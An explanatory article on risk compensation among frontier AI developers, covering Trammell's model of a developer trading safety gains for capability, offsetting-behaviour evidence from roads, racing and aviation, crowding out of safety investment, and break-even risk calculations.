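# Fixed risk tolerance at AI developers: when safety research buys speed instead of lower risk

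## The argument and where it comes from

Risk compensation occurs when people respond to a safety improvement by taking more risk, which offsets some, all or more than all of the improvement's benefit. Economists and psychologists developed the idea in the 1970s and 1980s, mostly to explain how drivers react to safer cars. In the 2020s a few researchers applied it to artificial intelligence. They worry that a company with a better safety technique will use it to build or release more capable systems sooner, leaving the risk about the same as before.

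The argument concerns frontier developers, the firms that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These firms, along with universities, non-profits and government institutes, do safety research, which is work on getting models to do what people intend, preventing misuse and finding dangerous behaviour before it does harm. Several developers have also published safety frameworks, policies on which capabilities require which safeguards before work or release continues. The worry is that if a missing safeguard is what holds a model back under such a policy, inventing that safeguard also allows the developer to release the model.

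### The premises

The argument needs four things to be true of a developer.

1. It has a fixed risk target, a level of risk that it accepts and returns to after its systems become safer or more dangerous.
2. It would build or release more than it now does if risk were no concern. The distance between the two is its restraint.
3. It notices when a technique has made its systems safer.
4. It has something to spend the gain on, such as a more capable model or an earlier release.

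If all four hold, a new safety technique changes what the developer builds, or when, and leaves the risk where it was.

If the developer has no fixed target and instead weighs the value of a stronger model against the danger, the risk need not stay at its old level. In the essay *Notes on risk compensation* (2024), the economist Philip Trammell works through a model in which the risk can end up lower, higher or unchanged.

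A developer without restraint already builds as fast as its money, chips and staff allow, so a safety technique makes the same systems safer and changes nothing else. In a comment under Trammell's essay, one reader said the whole argument depends on "meaningful restraint" and doubted that there was any at the time.

People also can't respond to a safety gain they don't perceive. *Societal perspectives on risk awareness and risk competence* gives the example of drivers, who are tempted to go faster by better brakes but not by a shatterproof windscreen. But a developer that overrates a safety technique will respond to a gain it never had, and end up with more risk than it started with.

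A developer may also have nothing to gain by taking more risk. Modeling Cooperation, a group that builds tools for studying AI competition, describes a performance boundary, the point at which more performance is out of reach or too costly however much risk a developer accepts. A developer at that boundary keeps its safety gains instead of trading them for performance. Trammell thinks commercial aviation is in roughly this position today. Flying an airliner recklessly would save the passengers only a few minutes and a small amount of money, so airlines have little reason to trade safety away.

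### A worked example

Suppose a developer accepts a 2 percent chance of catastrophe from its next model, and each step up a scale of capability adds 0.2 percentage points of risk. The developer therefore plans to stop at step 10. Researchers then find a technique that halves the risk at every step. If the developer released the model it had planned, the risk would now be 1 percent. That one-point reduction is the safety gain, the fall in risk that would follow if developers changed nothing else. But the developer still accepts a 2 percent risk, and each step now adds only 0.1 points, so it continues to step 20 and releases a much more capable model that also carries a 2 percent risk.

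How much capability the developer gains from a safety improvement depends on how steeply risk rises with capability. If risk doubled with every step in capability, a technique that halved it would let the developer take exactly one more step. That step would still cancel the whole safety gain, but the developer would get much less capability than if risk rose more gradually.

The offset is the share of the safety gain lost to changed behaviour:

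Offset = 1 − (actual fall in risk ÷ fall in risk at unchanged behaviour)

In the straight-line example the fall at unchanged behaviour is one percentage point, and the offset depends on where the developer stops.

| Developer stops at | Risk after the technique | Actual fall in risk | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 10, as planned | 1.0% | 1.0 point | 0% |
| Step 14 | 1.4% | 0.6 points | 40% (partial) |
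| Step 20 | 2.0% | none | 100% (full) |
| Step 24 | 2.4% | a rise of 0.4 points | 140% (more than full) |

A developer with a fixed target would choose step 24 only by mistake, such as by believing the technique had cut the risk by about 58 percent when the true figure was 50 percent. A developer with no target might choose it on purpose because it judged the stronger model worth the extra risk.

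So a strictly fixed target predicts an offset of 100 percent, a much stronger claim than the general idea that people respond to safety measures by taking more risk, which cancels some of the benefit. Evidence of a partial offset supports the general idea but counts against a strictly fixed target. Measuring the offset also requires estimating how far risk would have fallen if behaviour had not changed, and fifty years of research on cars shows how hard that is.

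### Evidence from roads and racetracks

In the mid to late 1960s, the US federal government required new cars to have seat belts for all occupants, energy-absorbing steering columns, penetration-resistant windshields, dual brakes and padded instrument panels. The economist Sam Peltzman studied the effect on road deaths and, according to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn’t*, found fewer deaths among people in cars, more among pedestrians and motorcyclists, and no fall in the total. His most confident result, reprinted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023), was that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate". In *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), Peltzman attributed this to drivers taking more risks because the rules had made accidents less harmful to them.

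The finding was contentious from the start. Several of the required features work without the driver ever feeling them, which makes a full offset surprising. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, noted that other researchers had found substantial reductions in occupant deaths, and that Peltzman had based his case on comparing trends in published death figures with economic and other variables. The economist David Henderson, who heard Peltzman present the work and later wrote the Econlib account, raised a different objection. He argued that driving faster benefits drivers by saving time, so a full offset means that they took their gain as speed rather than gaining nothing.

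In Peltzman's model, drivers trade travel time against danger and have no target level of risk. He found a full offset in the data, but his model doesn't require one. The idea of a fixed target comes from the psychologist Gerald Wilde, who in 1982 proposed risk homeostasis, the theory that people adopt a target level of risk and adjust their driving to stay at it, much as a thermostat holds a room at one temperature. The argument about AI developers, in its strict form, is a version of Wilde's theory. Cohen and Einav, in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, describe that theory as Peltzman's argument taken to an extreme.

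Wilde's favourite evidence came from countries that switched the side of the road on which people drive. *Does risk homoeostasis theory have implications for road safety*, a published debate between Wilde, Robertson and Pless, presents the case for the theory, which is that drivers at first overestimated the danger and drove with great care, then learned better and relaxed. After Sweden switched in 1967, insurance claims ran 40 percent lower for six weeks before returning to normal, and deaths were back at their old level within two years, according to Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers' Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015). This pattern fits a fixed risk target, but it is weak evidence for one because it would also appear if people were simply careful with an unfamiliar task and stopped being careful once it was familiar.

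The effect of safer cars on driving is hard to measure in ordinary traffic, because weather, alcohol, road conditions and the mix of vehicles all vary. Economists therefore turned to NASCAR, the American stock-car racing series, where similar cars and drivers of similar skill return to the same tracks and the organisers dictate the safety equipment. *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly* (Sobel and Nesbit, 2007) used races from 1972 to 1993 and found that a 10 percent improvement in car safety led to about 2 percent more reckless driving. If this means 10 percent fewer injuries per crash and 2 percent more crashes, injuries fall by roughly 8 percent instead of 10, so the extra recklessness offsets a little under one fifth of the safety gain. According to *Safer cars and offsetting behaviour* (Sex, Drugs and Economics, 2014), Andrew Maness later studied 662 races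 from 1994 to 2013 and put the increase in recklessness at up to 3.8 percent, which on the same rough reading is an offset of up to about a third.

Pope and Tollison (2010), in *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, treated a NASCAR rule requiring drivers to wear a head-and-neck restraint as a natural experiment. Serious injuries to drivers almost disappeared, but accidents per race rose, which put spectators and pit crews in more danger. The extra accidents offset little of the drivers' gain in safety, while leaving the people beside the track worse off, since the restraint did not protect them. This matters for AI because most of the people a catastrophe would harm do not work for an AI developer. Modeling Cooperation lists harm to outsiders among the factors that make new technologies prone to risk compensation.

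Two studies found something close to a full offset. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* found that safety changes in Formula One between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An exploration of the offset hypothesis using disaggregate data*, found that airbags and antilock brakes had no significant effect on collisions or injuries on public roads, even though safety-conscious drivers were more likely to have them. The researchers took this as a sign that drivers had traded the added safety for quicker trips.

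The largest body of work on seat belts is evidence against risk compensation. Cohen and Einav followed all US states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997, while one state after another made belts compulsory. They looked at deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, whom a seat belt can affect only by changing how the wearer drives. If belts made drivers careless, these deaths should have risen with belt use. Cohen and Einav found no significant rise, and a clear fall in deaths inside cars. They suggested that some earlier studies had found compensation because people buckle up where driving is dangerous, so belt use and deaths can rise together without one causing the other. *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) added 22 years of data and found much the same. Laws that let police stop a driver solely for not wearing a belt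 were associated with 5 to 9 percent fewer occupant deaths. A few of the paper's alternative calculations did show more deaths among people outside cars, so the null result isn't entirely consistent. Research on bicycle helmets has similar results. *Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour* (Esmaeilikia, Radun and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 23 studies, of which 18 gave risk compensation no support and only two supported it.

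### Why lags make the effect hard to measure

Trammell does not think null results settle the matter, mainly because behavior takes time to adjust. Drivers need time to learn that their cars have become safer, perhaps by seeing fewer friends hurt, and more time to change their habits. Speed limits may take even longer to change. A study that stops early will count the safety gain but miss the offset. If it runs for decades, roads, cars and laws all change, and the researcher can no longer tell which of them changed the death rate.

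Seat belt data provide a partial test of whether drivers gradually offset added safety by taking more risks. If they did, the benefit of a belt law should shrink over the years. Anderson and his colleagues estimated that it grew instead, with occupant deaths falling by around 5 percent in the year a law took effect and around 8 percent after four years or more. Growing compliance with the law could be hiding some compensation, but a large delayed offset would be hard to reconcile with these estimates.

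Another obstacle, besides delay, is that studies of seat belts measure different quantities, as Maheshri and Winston (2026) acknowledge in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*. They compared the main ways of estimating what belts do. Estimates based on crash tests and police reports of accidents show 40 to 60 percent fewer deaths with belts, while studies of whole populations find about 10 percent fewer. These results don't establish the 80 percent offset that the formula gives for 50 and 10. Careful drivers are more likely to wear belts in the first place, which makes belts look more effective in accident data even if nobody changes how they drive.

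On balance, the road evidence indicates that offset is usually partial, often small, and sometimes too small to detect. Full offset does occur, and the racing results suggest where to look for it. Trammell guesses that a racing driver gains so much from a little extra speed that added safety is quickly worth trading for it, whereas a commuter gains only a minute or two. Determining whether an AI developer is more like the racing driver requires evidence about AI developers rather than more traffic data.

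### How the idea reached AI

The formal work on AI began with a group around the political scientist Robert Trager. In 2022 he and several co-authors, including Allan Dafoe, Eoghan Stafford and Nicholas Emery-Xu, circulated a series of working papers on races to build risky technology. *Welfare Implications of Safety-Performance Tradeoffs in AI Safety Research*, from August of that year, is the closest to the present argument and deals with competing developers. Modeling Cooperation built an interactive version and introduced it with a puzzle. In the puzzle, researchers find a cheap way to make many AI systems act on human values, and they tell every company and government about it. A few years later, the systems that companies deploy are exactly as risky as before. The proposed explanation was risk compensation, made worse by competition between developers.

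By 2023, Guest and colleagues were calling this "the dangerous valley problem", as Trammell notes in his 2024 essay. Trammell wanted to know what drives the effect when there is only one developer and no race, a question he thought earlier models had overlooked. He wrote that he did not know whether the effect should be large or small in AI, and he edited the introduction to make this clearer after a reader worried that the essay might suggest otherwise.

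His AI example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people rate a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model towards the answers they prefer. The method makes models more reliable, which may have made some companies comfortable releasing models they would otherwise have held back. Trammell separates this from the complaint that the method directly helped developers build more capable systems. That complaint is about capability spillover, an increase in what models can do that comes directly from safety research and needs no change in accepted risk. The two effects are easy to confuse because both lead to stronger models arriving sooner, but they require different evidence. Researchers can look for spillover by testing a model with and without the technique, but to find risk compensation they have to know what the company would have released if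 the technique had never existed.

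## How a single developer turns a safety gain into capability

In Trammell's model, from *Notes on risk compensation*, a single developer with no rivals makes one decision, which is how capable to make an AI system it is about to deploy. The system will either prove safe or immediately cause an existential catastrophe, which in the model means the end of humanity. The developer has no risk target and picks the level of capability it likes best, given the existing safety work. Under one set of preferences, though, it ends up with the same risk however much safety work exists, just as if it had been aiming at a fixed target.

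### The set-up

C stands for how capable the system is, or how widely the developer deploys it. S stands for the amount of safety work behind it. The probability of survival is

P = exp(−C/S)

where exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Survival is certain at C = 0 and becomes less likely as capability rises, but more safety work slows the decline. A system with C = 1 has a 37 percent chance of being safe if S = 1 and a 61 percent chance if S = 2.

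The developer's utility, a number for how good it considers an outcome, is zero after a catastrophe. If humanity survives, it is

U = C + k

Trammell defines one unit of capability as whatever amount adds one unit of utility, so the straight line relating the two is less restrictive than it looks. He also assumes that utility keeps rising without limit, which makes more capability always worth having. That assumption is restrictive, and he relaxes it later.

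The constant k is how much better the developer considers life without the dangerous system than a catastrophe. A positive k means that life without it is better than extinction, which Trammell takes to be the usual case. If k is zero, the developer thinks the two are equally bad, and if k is negative, it would rather risk extinction than go without. Because a catastrophe counts as zero, the developer's expected utility is the chance of survival times the utility of surviving:

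Expected utility = exp(−C/S) × (C + k)

The order of events also matters. In Trammell's model, outside researchers do the safety work first, and the developer then chooses C knowing what S is. If the developer fixed its capability first, nothing could offset safety work that outsiders added later. Trammell thinks people often assume this second order without noticing, and he gives the example of the formula that the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours uses to compare causes by importance, tractability and neglectedness.

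### What the developer chooses

To find the best C, differentiate expected utility with respect to C and set the result to zero:

−(1/S) × exp(−C/S) × (C + k) + exp(−C/S) = 0

Dividing by exp(−C/S) leaves (C + k)/S = 1, so the best choice is

C = S − k

When S is smaller than a positive k, this formula gives a negative number, and the developer chooses C = 0 instead. Otherwise, putting C = S − k back into the survival formula gives

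P = exp(−(1 − k/S))

If k = 0, S drops out, and the probability of survival is exp(−1), or about 37 percent, regardless of safety work. Doubling the safety work leads to a system that is twice as capable and just as dangerous, an offset of 100 percent.

As safety work grows, k/S approaches zero, so survival falls towards 37 percent if k is positive and rises towards it if k is negative.

| Safety work S | Capability chosen (k = 1) | Survival (k = 1) | Survival (k = 0) | Survival (k = −1) |
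|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 37% | 14% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 37% | 22% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 37% | 29% |

In the k = 1 columns, survival surprisingly falls as S rises. At S = 1, the technology is so dangerous that the developer doesn't use it, and everyone survives. At S = 2, the developer finds the risk worth taking and chooses C = 1, and survival is 61 percent. If S then rose to 4 and the developer stayed at C = 1, survival would rise to 78 percent. But the developer moves to C = 3, and survival drops to 47 percent, an offset of about 178 percent by the formula in the previous section.

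The developer keeps adding capability until one more unit would raise its utility and lower the chance of survival by the same proportion. Each unit lowers the chance of survival by a proportion 1/S and raises utility by a proportion 1/(C + k). Doubling S halves the reduction in survival, so the developer expands until C + k has doubled. If k = 0, C doubles too, so C/S and the risk stay the same. If k = 1, doubling C + k from 2 to 4 triples C from 1 to 3, so capability grows faster than safety work.

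### Who loses when survival falls

The developer gains from safety work by its own standards even when the chance of survival falls, because it gets more in return for accepting more danger. With k = 1, its expected utility is 1 at S = 1, 1.21 at S = 2 and 1.89 at S = 4. Trammell thinks many people believe that a rational actor would offset a safety gain only partially, and these numbers are a counterexample.

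Someone outside the company might value each unit of capability as much as the developer does but value life without AI much more, putting k at 5. That person's expected utility is 5 at S = 1, falls to 3.64 at S = 2, and recovers only to 3.78 at S = 4. The same safety work is a gain for the developer and a loss for the outsider, so calling it a failure assumes that the two have different preferences.

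One commenter under *Notes on risk compensation* doubted that developers and safety researchers differ in this way. The commenter would struggle to tell a developer from an outside safety researcher given only the utility each assigns to every combination of safety and capability. Many people in both groups expect enormous benefits from advanced AI. In the commenter's view, the two groups mostly disagree about how large the risk is.

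Trammell replied that if two people hoped for the same great benefits from AI, but one cared mainly about people alive today and the other about the whole long-run future, he could guess better than chance which was the safety researcher. He would expect it to be the second. The commenter answered that even someone focused on the far future should accept some risk from AI, because AI could help with other threats to humanity. Trammell agreed that disagreements about the facts might matter more than differences in preferences. He added that the logic of compensation stays the same if the two sides' estimates of the risk differ only by a constant factor, but changes if they disagree about how much additional safety work helps.

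The objection is reasonable as far as safety researchers go, but it leaves out most of the people at risk. The commenter argued that safety researchers are far more optimistic about AI's benefits than the rest of humanity, which suggests that the public's k is higher than either group's.

### Safety work as a price cut

Trammell also explains the result with vegetables. A shopper divides a fixed budget between carrots and potatoes. The government wants people to eat more carrots, so it pays for better carrot farming, which makes carrots cheaper. The shopper will probably buy more carrots, but the effect on potatoes depends on her tastes. If she thinks one vegetable is as good as the other, she switches to carrots and buys fewer potatoes. If she likes a particular mixture in her stew, she spends some of the savings on potatoes. In an intermediate case, which economists call Cobb-Douglas preferences,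 her utility is the number of carrots multiplied by the number of potatoes. She then always spends the same share of her budget on each, so cheaper carrots don't change how many potatoes she buys.

Doubling S lets the developer have twice the capability at the same chance of survival. If k = 0, its expected utility is P × C, the Cobb-Douglas case, and it chooses the same chance of survival as before. If k is positive, expected utility is P × C + k × P. The extra term gives survival some value even without capability, which makes the two goods partly interchangeable. Because capability has become easier to get, the developer then shifts towards it and away from survival. In this model, a government that wants more capability should therefore fund safety work.

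*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models competing developers and looks at a different price, that of computing power. Raising this price for every developer makes AI safer only if safety responds more strongly, in percentage terms, to spending on safety than to spending on performance. In that case, developers cut performance by more than they cut safety. The effect on safety therefore depends on which price changes and what developers cut in response.

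### How much depends on the formula

The price reading doesn't require an exponential curve. Trammell states the condition that it does require: for any two amounts of safety work, S and S′, there must be a number m such that

P(C, S) = P(mC, S′) for every C

Moving from S to S′ stretches the survival curve sideways by the same factor, m, at every level of capability. For the exponential curve, m is S′/S.

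When k = 0, this is enough to keep survival constant. Under the new amount of safety work, a system of capability mC is exactly as safe as a system of capability C was before, and it is worth m times as much. Every option has improved by the same factor, so their ranking hasn't changed. If the developer preferred C before, it now prefers mC, and survival stays the same.

This argument assumes that the developer has a preferred level of capability. Trammell's other example of a suitable curve, P = S/(C + S), meets the condition, but the probability of survival falls so slowly that, with k = 0, expected utility keeps rising with capability, so the developer never has a reason to stop. The argument therefore also requires that danger eventually grow fast enough to outweigh the benefit of more capability.

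Real safety techniques need not stretch the curve evenly, but Trammell argues that they must still, to some extent, reduce the risk added by each increase in capability. Survival is already certain at C = 0, so safety work can improve it only at higher levels of capability, and the benefit must grow with capability over at least part of that range.

A commenter questioned the formula because it makes every system above C = 0 at least slightly dangerous, whereas some useful applications of AI plainly carry no risk of existential catastrophe. Trammell answered that C = 0 can stand for the most capable system that is certain to be safe, rather than for no AI at all. The benefits of such harmless AI then count towards k, which makes k more likely to be positive and safety work more likely to lower the chance of survival.

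He also checked whether the result would change if the danger set in gradually, with a curve that is flat near C = 0. He used P = 1 − C²/S, with P = 0 once C exceeds √S. With k = 0, the developer maximises C − C³/S, chooses C = √(S/3), and has a survival probability of two thirds, which is also the same for every S.

But Trammell's relabelling works only if the harmless zone stays the same size as safety work increases. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses a model that assumes safety research expands this zone, which it calls the safety range. The range covers the levels of capability that a developer can build or deploy without danger, and deployment beyond it is unsafe. A developer that knows where the range ends can turn every safety advance into capability without taking any risk.

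Under the same condition, survival can stay at 37 percent, 67 percent or, if the danger begins at a sharp and visible threshold, 100 percent. The 37 percent comes from the exponential curve and is not an estimate of the risk an AI company would accept. The finding that survival stays constant when k = 0 is more robust. The prediction that safety work makes things worse when k is positive also depends on the danger increasing gradually, because a developer has no reason to cross a sharp threshold it can see.

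### When more capability stops being useful

The assumption that more capability is always worth having is the easiest to reject, since a developer can reach its performance boundary. Trammell caps C at that boundary. Below the cap, the developer chooses C = S − k, as before. Once S reaches the cap plus k, the developer has all the capability it can use, and further safety work only raises the chance of survival.

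With k = 1 and a limit of C = 3, the results are as follows.

| Safety work S | Capability chosen | Survival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 (the limit) | 47% |
| 8 | 3 | 69% |
| 30 | 3 | 90% |

As S increases, survival falls and then slowly recovers, because the first safety improvements make a dangerous technology worth using and later ones make it safe. Survival is 61 percent at S = 2, returns to that level at S = 6, and reaches 99 percent at about S = 300. A safety researcher who saw only the part of the table from S = 1 to S = 4 would conclude that the work was harmful, while one who joined at S = 4 would conclude that it was helpful.

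The distance between the chosen capability and the limit is the developer's restraint, and compensation disappears when restraint does.

Trammell distrusts the sudden change at S = 4, where the developer goes from using all its safety gains to increase capability to using none. He doubts that making aircraft 1 percent safer would make pilots 1 percent more careless or people fly 1 percent more, but he expects a small increase. In a more realistic version of the model, the benefits of capability level off gradually as they approach their peak. The last bit of benefit then requires a large increase in capability and a correspondingly large increase in danger, so the developer stops slightly short of the peak. Each further safety improvement moves it a little closer, and the offset from added capability shrinks without quite reaching zero.

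His example of a case far from the limit is heroin. People use it much less than alcohol, presumably in large part because it is so dangerous, and it kills fewer people. If someone made heroin as safe as alcohol, he thinks it would probably become more popular than alcohol is now and eventually cause more deaths. Laws and social disapproval also keep heroin use down, but the thought experiment makes it easier to imagine a safety gain that increases total harm.

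### Aviation as an example of the U

Aviation is Trammell's example of a technology that has passed the low point. If aircraft still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, hardly anyone would fly, and fewer people would die in crashes than do today. Early safety improvements therefore led to more deaths by making air travel worth the risk.

The yearly totals fit this account. *The Highest Aircraft Accident Fatality Rate Occurred in 1972* (Kusnandar, 2022) reports 2,389 deaths in 75 accidents that year, the worst toll in a series that runs from 1942 to 2021. The airlines' trade association, IATA (2026), counted 394 deaths on board among 38.7 million flights in 2025. That death toll was about double the average for the five years to 2025. The two counts may not cover the same kinds of flight, so their exact ratio means little.

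The risk to each passenger has fallen throughout the decades for which there are good figures. MIT News, in *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*, reports one death per 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 and one per 13.7 million in 2018–2022, a 39-fold improvement, with progress in every period between. The U therefore describes survival across all flying, including flights nobody would have taken if aircraft had stayed as dangerous as they were.

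Aviation also differs from the simple model in that people kept flying more after 1972, so use never stopped at a fixed limit. Deaths fell because the risk per flight fell faster than the number of passengers grew. That is closer to the version in which benefits level off gradually. But cheaper tickets and rising incomes presumably account for much of the growth, so it would be wrong to count all of it as an offset.

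### When outside work replaces the developer's own

So far the developer has done no safety work itself. If it does, outside researchers can fail to reduce risk in another way. Suppose the developer was going to do 4 units of safety work and outsiders contribute 1. The developer might cut its own work to 3. S is still 4, and capability and survival don't change. Economists call this crowding out. Trammell distinguishes it from risk compensation, in which the safety work remains and the developer responds by raising C. He left the developer's own safety work out of his main model to study compensation alone.

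Lawyers and economists who study accidents make a similar distinction. A footnote in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) separates activity, such as how many miles someone drives, from care, such as how cautiously they drive each mile. In these terms, a developer increases its activity when it builds or deploys more capable AI and reduces its care when it does less safety work.

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, gives a clear model of crowding out. One company supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a customer-service chatbot. The chatbot might give customers unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking, which would damage the agency's reputation. Both the supplier and the agencies can pay for extra safety training. Each agency has a level of safety training that maximises its profit, and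 it pays for whatever the supplier hasn't already provided:

Agency's own investment = desired total − supplier's contribution (or zero, if the supplier provides more than the desired total)

Tsoy's model measures the supplier's contribution by how useful it is to the agency, since general training data is less useful than data about travel bookings. Until the supplier provides more than the agencies want, each effective unit it adds replaces one of theirs, so the total stays the same. The agencies therefore return to a fixed level of safety, as a developer with a fixed risk target would, but without using a more capable model. Tsoy's model covers everyday errors and excludes catastrophic risks, for which reputation and profits may be a much weaker guide to a company's spending.

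Crowding out can also exceed 100 percent. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a general developer whose system specialists adapt for particular uses. If a regulator imposes a weak safety standard on the specialists alone, the general developer can put less effort into safety because the specialists will have to meet the standard. In one worked example with three uses, two ended up less safe than with no regulation. Tsoy finds no such reversal in his model, which includes competition between the firms and bargaining over the supplier's fees, so the result depends on how the market works.

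Crowding out and compensation leave different evidence and need different remedies. Crowding out changes a developer's safety budget and staffing, while compensation changes what it builds and when it releases it. A rule requiring a minimum of safety spending could prevent crowding out but leave the developer free to raise capability, while a limit on capability could prevent compensation but leave the developer free to cut safety spending. Crowding out should be worst for research that a company has commercial reasons to do anyway, whereas compensation can follow from any technique that makes a stronger model acceptable.

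### What happens before the developer adjusts

In Trammell's model, the developer responds at once. In practice, the developer needs time to learn about a technique, trust it and train a more capable system. The safety gain lasts until that system arrives, so survival in the k = 1 example stays at 78 percent in the meantime.

Lags therefore make safety work more valuable than it would seem from the final outcome alone, and Trammell gives them as one reason to expect only partial compensation in most fields. As with cars, lags also make compensation easy to miss, because a month after a safety paper appears, it is too early to look for it.

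### Which safety work the model favours

Trammell concludes that people whose only aim is to raise the chance of survival should prefer work that developers will take a long time to offset. They should also prefer work that makes survival, rather than capability, easier to achieve. This means making the moderately capable systems a company was going to deploy anyway much safer, without doing the same for the stronger systems it was holding back.

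In the earlier example with k = 1 and S = 2, the developer chooses C = 1 and survival is 61 percent. If a technique doubles S for every system, the developer moves to C = 3 and survival falls to 47 percent. If the technique doubles S only for systems up to C = 1, the developer's expected utility at C = 1 rises from 1.21 to 1.56, while any stronger system would give it less than 1.21. The developer therefore stays at C = 1, and survival rises to 78 percent. Survival is higher with the narrower technique, but the developer would prefer the broader one.

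The choice also depends on k. Where people are more content with life without AI, techniques that make survival easier to achieve do more good, and techniques that make capability easier to achieve do less good or more harm. Trammell suggests that k might be higher in the United States than in China because Americans are richer. If so, making American systems safer across the board would induce more compensation, all else equal. He offers this as an illustration and notes that the comparison could go the other way.

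Crowding out is an argument against the advice to concentrate on moderately capable systems. Companies already have reasons to make their next product safe, so outside work on it may only replace their own. Research on systems years away is less likely to do this, but it is also the most likely to make those systems acceptable to build. Trammell acknowledges the conflict, but his model can't resolve it because it leaves out the developer's own safety work.

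He also suggests looking beyond safety techniques, for example to policies that both require more safety work and limit capability. With C held fixed, the developer cannot turn the safety gain into more capability, and more safety work always raises survival.

To apply this to a particular technique, researchers would need to know how much it changes S. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) notes that nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research lowers the hazard, which is the chance per month of a catastrophe given that none has happened yet. Researchers therefore can't tell whether a new technique doubles S or adds only a hundredth as much, or which side of the U it falls on.

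## How the size of the prize sets the risk a developer accepts

A developer that expects a new model to earn a billion dollars has less reason to risk a catastrophe than one that expects it to earn a trillion. If developers weigh risks this way, the risk they accept changes with the stakes, so a fixed risk target describes them only while the stakes stay the same.

### The break-even risk

Suppose a developer has to decide whether to deploy one finished system. Let G be its gain if the system works safely and L its loss if the system causes a catastrophe, both measured against not deploying. If p is the probability of catastrophe, deploying has an expected value of

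(1 − p) × G − p × L

Setting this to zero gives the highest risk at which deployment is still worthwhile, the break-even risk:

p* = G / (G + L)

With L = 9 and G = 1, the developer breaks even at a risk of p* = 10 percent. If the prize doubles to G = 2, p* rises to 2/11, or about 18 percent, although the developer is no more careless than before. Halving L instead would have the same effect, because p* depends only on the ratio of G to L.

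A developer that can choose how capable to make its system will usually accept less than the break-even risk. In Trammell's model, G is the capability C and L is the constant k. With k = 1 and S = 4, the developer chooses C = 3. The break-even risk at that capability is 75 percent, but the developer accepts a risk of only 53 percent.

A safety technique can increase risk when a larger prize is available. Suppose a developer with L = 9 can release either a weaker model worth 1 or a stronger one worth 2, and researchers find a technique that halves the risk of both.

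| | Risk, weaker model | Expected value | Risk, stronger model | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the technique | 8% | 0.20 | 22% | −0.42 |
| After the technique | 4% | 0.60 | 11% | 0.79 |

Without the technique, the developer releases the weaker model and runs a risk of 8 percent. With it, the developer prefers the stronger model, which carries a risk of 11 percent. Staying with the weaker model would have reduced the risk to 4 percent, so the offset is 175 percent.

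### Whose gains and losses count

For a company, G is mostly profit and a higher share price, and L is the value of the business plus any damages it has to pay. Limited liability caps that loss, because shareholders can't lose more than they invested. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion could add $200 billion to its value by releasing a model, and the worst accident would do $9 trillion of damage. If the company had to pay for all the damage, its break-even risk would be about 2 percent. But its shareholders can lose only the $1 trillion the company is worth, however much damage the accident does, so their break-even risk is about 17 percent.

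Leaders also have personal stakes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that people who take part in a successful launch might gain disproportionate "profits and glory". The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, suspects that glory and ambition drive Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, more than commercial incentives do. That is one critic's reading, but if it is right, estimates of G based on profit alone are too low.

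Society's G includes new medicines and faster economic growth, and its L includes the lives of people with no connection to the company. If the developer receives a share a of society's gain and bears a share b of its loss, its own break-even risk is

p* = aG / (aG + bL)

With G = 1 and L = 9 for society, society breaks even at a risk of 10 percent. A developer that receives a tenth of the gain but bears only a hundredth of the loss breaks even at 53 percent. If the two shares are equal, the developer and society break even at the same risk. A developer that receives 1 percent of the gain and bears 2 percent of the loss is more cautious than society, breaking even at about 5 percent. This could happen with an ordinary accident that ruins the company, if most of the benefits of its product go to customers.

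The comparison is less favourable for extinction, because a founder would lose one life, like everyone else, but would receive far more than an average share of the gains if AI went well.

The economist Charles Jones estimates how much society has to lose in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025). US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules, so avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of GDP per head. In his baseline case, AI carries a 1 percent extinction risk over the next decade, and spending can remove at most half of it. Under these assumptions, society should spend 15.8 percent of GDP a year on reducing the risk. The average across 10 million simulations with different assumptions is 8.1 percent, although the best amount to spend is zero in a third of the simulations, because the risk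 is small or hard to reduce.

These figures include no value for future generations. Shulman and Thornley likewise argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis is enough to justify much more government spending on catastrophic risks.

Jones concludes that AI companies' actions have "huge externalities", meaning large effects on people who have no say in them. But his model takes the development of AI as given, so it leaves out risk compensation, which would make safety spending reduce risk by less than he calculates.

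### How much risk economic growth is worth

In an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Jones asked how much extinction risk a society should accept for growth. In his first model, AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent chance of extinction each year it is used. Society chooses how many years to use the AI.

A year of life in the United States is worth about six times a year's consumption. Society should keep running the AI until that multiple reaches 10, the ratio of growth (10 percent) to danger (1 percent). Life becomes more valuable as people get richer, because they have more to live for and each additional dollar matters less. How quickly its value rises depends on the curvature of utility, which is how fast additional consumption stops adding to well-being.

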